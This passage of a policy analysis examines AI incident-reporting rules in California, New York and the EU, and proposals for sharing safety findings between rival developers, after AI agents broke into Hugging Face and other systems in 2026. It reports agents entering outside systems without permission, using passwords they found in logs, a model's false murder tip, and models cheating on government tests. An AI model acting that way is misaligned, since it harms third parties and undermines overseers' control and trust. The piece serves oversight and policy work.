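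- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. By the same standard, the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models probably did not have to be reported either, and Claude's false murder tip almost certainly did not. A near miss could qualify only under the last of the law's four categories, and only if the model had deceived its developer.

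Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued in July that the Hugging Face attack showed the need for better rules on sharing information. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. That bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, but only if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have disputed whether the attack met that condition.

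In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request fits OpenAI's interests as well as its stated concern for safety. OpenAI had already disclosed its failure to the public, so a wider reporting duty would add little burden for that incident and would require its rivals to disclose theirs.

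The European rules are broader because the code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when they hurt nobody. Companies that sign the code have five days to make a first report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. Meta refused, but the act's general duty still applies to it. The Hugging Face attack may well have been reportable in Europe, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders would not necessarily know whether OpenAI filed one.

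Two further provisions of SB 53 could expose hidden problems. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they report catastrophic dangers or certain violations of the act to the authorities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack. An employee in that position might now go to the state, but the law would protect them only if their warning fell into one of those categories.

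None of these measures has yet produced figures that rival developers could learn from. California's first yearly summary is not due before 2027, New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission does not seem to have published any count of reports about frontier models. California still has to decide much about how its law will work in practice. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the state's choices will affect how other governments regulate AI.

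### What a rival would learn, and when

By 6 July 2026, OpenAI's staff had proof that agents under test had taken control of an internal service. If each law had been in force and had covered this event, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | Report due | Who would have known |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 9 July | An office in New York's financial regulator |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 11 July | The AI Office in Brussels |
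| California, 15 days | 21 July | The Office of Emergency Services |
| California's yearly summary | 2027 | The legislature and the governor |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so only New York's deadline falls clearly before the attack. Even then, the officials would have had no duty to tell Anthropic or Hugging Face. California's deadline falls on the day OpenAI made its own announcement.

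SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to rival developers. The yearly summary will combine the reports and remove names. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the summary gives only the number of reports and mentions that two of the three involved loss of control, Google won't have enough detail to search its own records for similar incidents.

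A regulator could do two more useful things with the same reports. It could send an *alert* within a day or two, describing what the model did, what kind of system it was running on and how to look for similar cases. It could also publish a *pooled summary* every few months. An invented example shows how much detail this would need:

*Four developers reported agents that used passwords they had found in logs. Three of the four agents had a network connection they did not need for their task. Two developers found the problem by searching for logins during tests, and two learned of it from an outsider.*

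A safety team could act on each of those sentences, and none reveals a training method. Aviation's confidential reporting system publishes both alerts and lessons drawn from multiple reports.

With so few developers, readers might still guess who was involved. A legislature could address this by letting a regulator order every developer to search for the same behaviour and answer by a certain date, which a voluntary body cannot do. The regulator could then publish one account of all the cases. A company that found nothing would have to report that, so readers would be less likely to assume a company's systems are safe just because it has reported no problems.

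The receiving office would need people who understand AI agents. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and it may struggle to judge which technical reports matter to Google. SB 53 already lets the office accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. If Congress or a federal agency wrote such a rule, a federal body with more AI experts could receive the reports instead.

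### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

Rivals may also need to hear that a model has acquired a dangerous ability before the model causes an incident. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed a system for this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They based it on software security, where a central body is often told about a flaw and makes sure the people who can fix it hear first.

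Three groups take part. *Finders*, such as developers and outside testers, discover what a model can do. A *coordinator* collects their evidence, through voluntary or mandatory reports, and decides which findings matter. *Defenders*, such as government agencies, investigate further and prepare countermeasures. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can take over the software that controls water pumps:

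1. The developer sends the coordinator the test, the result and its estimate of how much help the model needed.
2. The coordinator asks an expert on water systems whether the attack would work outside the test.
3. It tells the software's maker and the agencies that protect water supplies, so that they can start closing the gap.
4. It asks other developers whether their models can do the same.

The last step matters most for rivals and is also the most delicate. News that a competitor's unreleased model can do something reveals a coming product and may encourage others to pursue the same ability. The coordinator could reduce this problem by sending rivals the test without the score. Meta would learn that it should check whether its next model can attack water pumps, and it would probably guess that some company's model had passed the test, but it wouldn't learn whose or how well it did.

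Such a system could have warned defenders and other developers about the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic published the model's system card in April 2026.

The proposal works better for warning people about known dangers than for finding unknown ones. For example, a developer that never tests for attacks on water pumps will have no findings about them to report. The system also depends on the coordinating agency's judgement about what to forward. If it forwards every test result, recipients will soon struggle to find the important ones.

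### Easterly's weekly council

In the Oman Observer in August 2026, Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, proposed that the government convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from rival companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities with top intelligence and security officials. Their discussions would include models that anyone can download and intelligence about foreign developers.

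The council would consider "the most dangerous plausible story" behind these signals and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, gaps in the council's knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

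The single official is the best part of the proposal. Before the airliner plot of December 2009, the National Counterterrorism Center had the reports it needed, but nobody there was responsible for putting them together. A weekly meeting might also have helped in July 2026. The FBI had heard of the Hugging Face attack well before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If an FBI official had described the attack at a meeting before then, someone from OpenAI might have checked whether its agents were responsible. But the council could not have prevented the break-in unless OpenAI had brought up the takeover of 5 or 6 July, which OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand.

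Easterly says the council would need no new agency or law. As evidence that rivals would take part, she cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which she set up at CISA in 2021. It brought together technology companies, infrastructure operators and officials to exchange threat information and plan defences. AI companies later joined, and in January 2025 the group published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems. Easterly calls the collaborative imperfect and hard work, but says it showed that "fierce competitors would cooperate on security when government convenes them with purpose."

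The collaborative's best-known success came in December 2021, when attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, software used inside thousands of products. Members compared what they were seeing and helped CISA tell the public which products were affected. But by early 2024 some outside experts had stopped contributing, and they complained to reporters about how CISA ran the group. Later that year CISA's own advisory committee urged the agency to clarify the group's goals and who should belong.

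The response to Log4j is good evidence that rivals will cooperate against a common attacker, but weaker evidence that they would admit their own failures, since a company that reported attacks on Log4j was describing a flaw in somebody else's free software. OpenAI, by contrast, would have been telling its main competitors and the FBI that it had lost control of its agents. Easterly also built the collaborative, so she has a reason to judge it favorably, although she acknowledges that it lacked "cadence and consequence", meaning regular meetings and someone obliged to act.

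Classification would also be a problem, because most of the engineers who could search Google's records for a misbehaving agent have no security clearance and could not read the weekly assessment. The council would have to write an unclassified version, like the text below the tearline in an intelligence report, and send it out the same day. Developers outside the council would need that version even more.

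The council would also depend on the White House's interest. The Straits Times reported in September that President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes". A president with that view could appoint the responsible official and then ignore him. The system built after 2001 to share terrorism information similarly lost its manager when other priorities came to seem more important.

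### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an organisation that would test the most powerful models before release, with industry paying most of the cost. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027.

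The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

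The companies modeled the new authority on FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers, though the resemblance is limited so far. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the authority would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors.

| | FINRA | The planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public, because the law requires it | Undecided, with Meta and many developers of downloadable models probably outside the first round |
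| Who supervises it | The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency | No government body |
| What it can do to members | Fine, suspend or expel them | Not yet set out |
| Incident reports | Firms must report listed events within 30 days | It would write the standards for reports |

FINRA can compel its members because a broker it expels generally loses the right to do business with the public. A developer that left the AI authority could keep selling its models, so the authority would have to rely on customers, insurers or governments to insist on membership.

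The reporting standard could still be useful. Google kept three break-ins from the public because it did not think they required disclosure, while Anthropic and OpenAI announced similar ones. If all three companies agreed that an agent entering an outside system is an incident, whether or not it does damage, Google could not easily apply its own threshold. It is unclear from reports of the plan who would receive such notices. FINRA tells its members about common failures it finds at other firms, and the AI authority would need to do the same for its standard to help rival developers.

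As of late September, the working group was still discussing who should run the authority. The names included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the group had not formally approached everyone on the list. The group also had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

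Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. Other critics fear that developers of downloadable models would have little say in the rules. These objections are serious for an authority that could keep products off the market, but they matter less for a shared definition of an incident, which would cost a small company little to follow. The authority could also invite companies such as Cohere to help write the definition.

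A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations that don't solve the problem. The Forum already has a channel for sharing information, and the authority's founders are all Forum members. They have not publicly explained what the authority would learn about incidents that the Forum cannot.

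### The White House accord and government tests

On 4 September 2026, Wiener and two other state legislators, from New York and Illinois, had also asked the leading companies for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with six companies, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review both. The text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding",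 but it has no penalties.

In early December, the companies agreed on dates for five commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The commitments include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

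None of these commitments requires a company to tell its rivals anything. Competitors may learn from the announced plans which controls other companies think necessary, but a company can keep an auditor's findings about a failure private. The accord covers xAI, which is outside the Forum's agreement. Microsoft and Amazon are part of that agreement but did not sign the accord.

Auditors could pass safety findings between developers without any new institution. If one firm audits OpenAI, Google and Meta, it will see three companies' failures, as the testing contractor Irregular did in July, but its contracts will normally forbid it to discuss them. The companies could add a clause letting the auditor describe a failure to its other clients after removing the company's name and trade secrets. They are choosing auditors now, so this would be a good time to negotiate that clause.

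Government testing agreements have the same gap. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. According to the public announcement, the institute would give the companies feedback on how to make their models safer. The announcement did not mention any duty to share one company's results with another, and a company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model if it expected that. Still, a government tester can compare models without naming them. When the UK's institute found that all five models it examined tried to cheat on its tests, every developer learned that the problem was not limited to its own model.

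### Would a duty to report make companies say less?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting duties can discourage companies from sharing warnings voluntarily. It also expects that such duties would make serious reports harder to find among minor ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. Short deadlines could make reports unreliable if officials expect a full explanation immediately. A reporting law also does not provide the government with staff who can respond.

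Some of these problems have known remedies. For example, the EU code lets a company send a short first report, update it about every four weeks and explain the cause at the end. But the fusion centres' many unhelpful reports support the Forum's worry about the volume of reports.

The argument that reporting laws discourage voluntary sharing is weaker. A company covered by SB 53 must report a critical incident once it discovers one, whether or not it tells a competitor. Telling the competitor creates no new duty to report, although it leaves evidence of when the company knew. The Forum is right about near misses, because a badly written law could turn a voluntary message into an admission that something reportable had happened.

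Voluntary schemes have the opposite weakness, because the most serious incidents are usually the most damaging to disclose. A company can share a jailbreak with little risk, but it may lose customers and face lawsuits if it admits that its agents attacked a third party. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face attack. A class action in San Francisco makes claims under the state's computer fraud law. OpenAI probably could not have hidden its role for long, since Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. But a company whose agents left no such trace will see that OpenAI was sued after disclosing its role, and may decide to stay silent.

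A duty only overcomes this reluctance if hiding an incident costs more than reporting it. Suppose a confidential report costs a company $10 million in staff time and legal risk, and officials would discover one hidden incident in five. Suppose also that the company has a turnover of $50 billion. (These figures are invented, but the fines are the legal maximums.)

| Law | Largest fine | Average cost of hiding (one fifth of the fine) |
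|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| EU | $1.5 billion | $300 million |

On these figures, only the European fine would change the company's decision. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but even a tenth of it would be enough. The American fines would be too small even if officials discovered every hidden incident. Companies may still obey, because exposure after a cover-up would bring lawsuits and lost customers as well as a fine, and because many people follow the law without calculating. Raising the chance of discovery would also help. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but legislators dropped the requirement.

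A law could require developers to report any case in which a model entered an outside system without permission or took control of an internal one, since a company can recognise either event without estimating the risk of catastrophe. Reporting near misses would be voluntary, and a court could not use a prompt voluntary report as evidence against the company that sent it. Anyone who sued could still obtain the underlying logs, so a company could not keep evidence of an accident out of court by reporting it. The office that received the mandatory and voluntary reports would have to alert other developers within a few days or record why it had decided not to.
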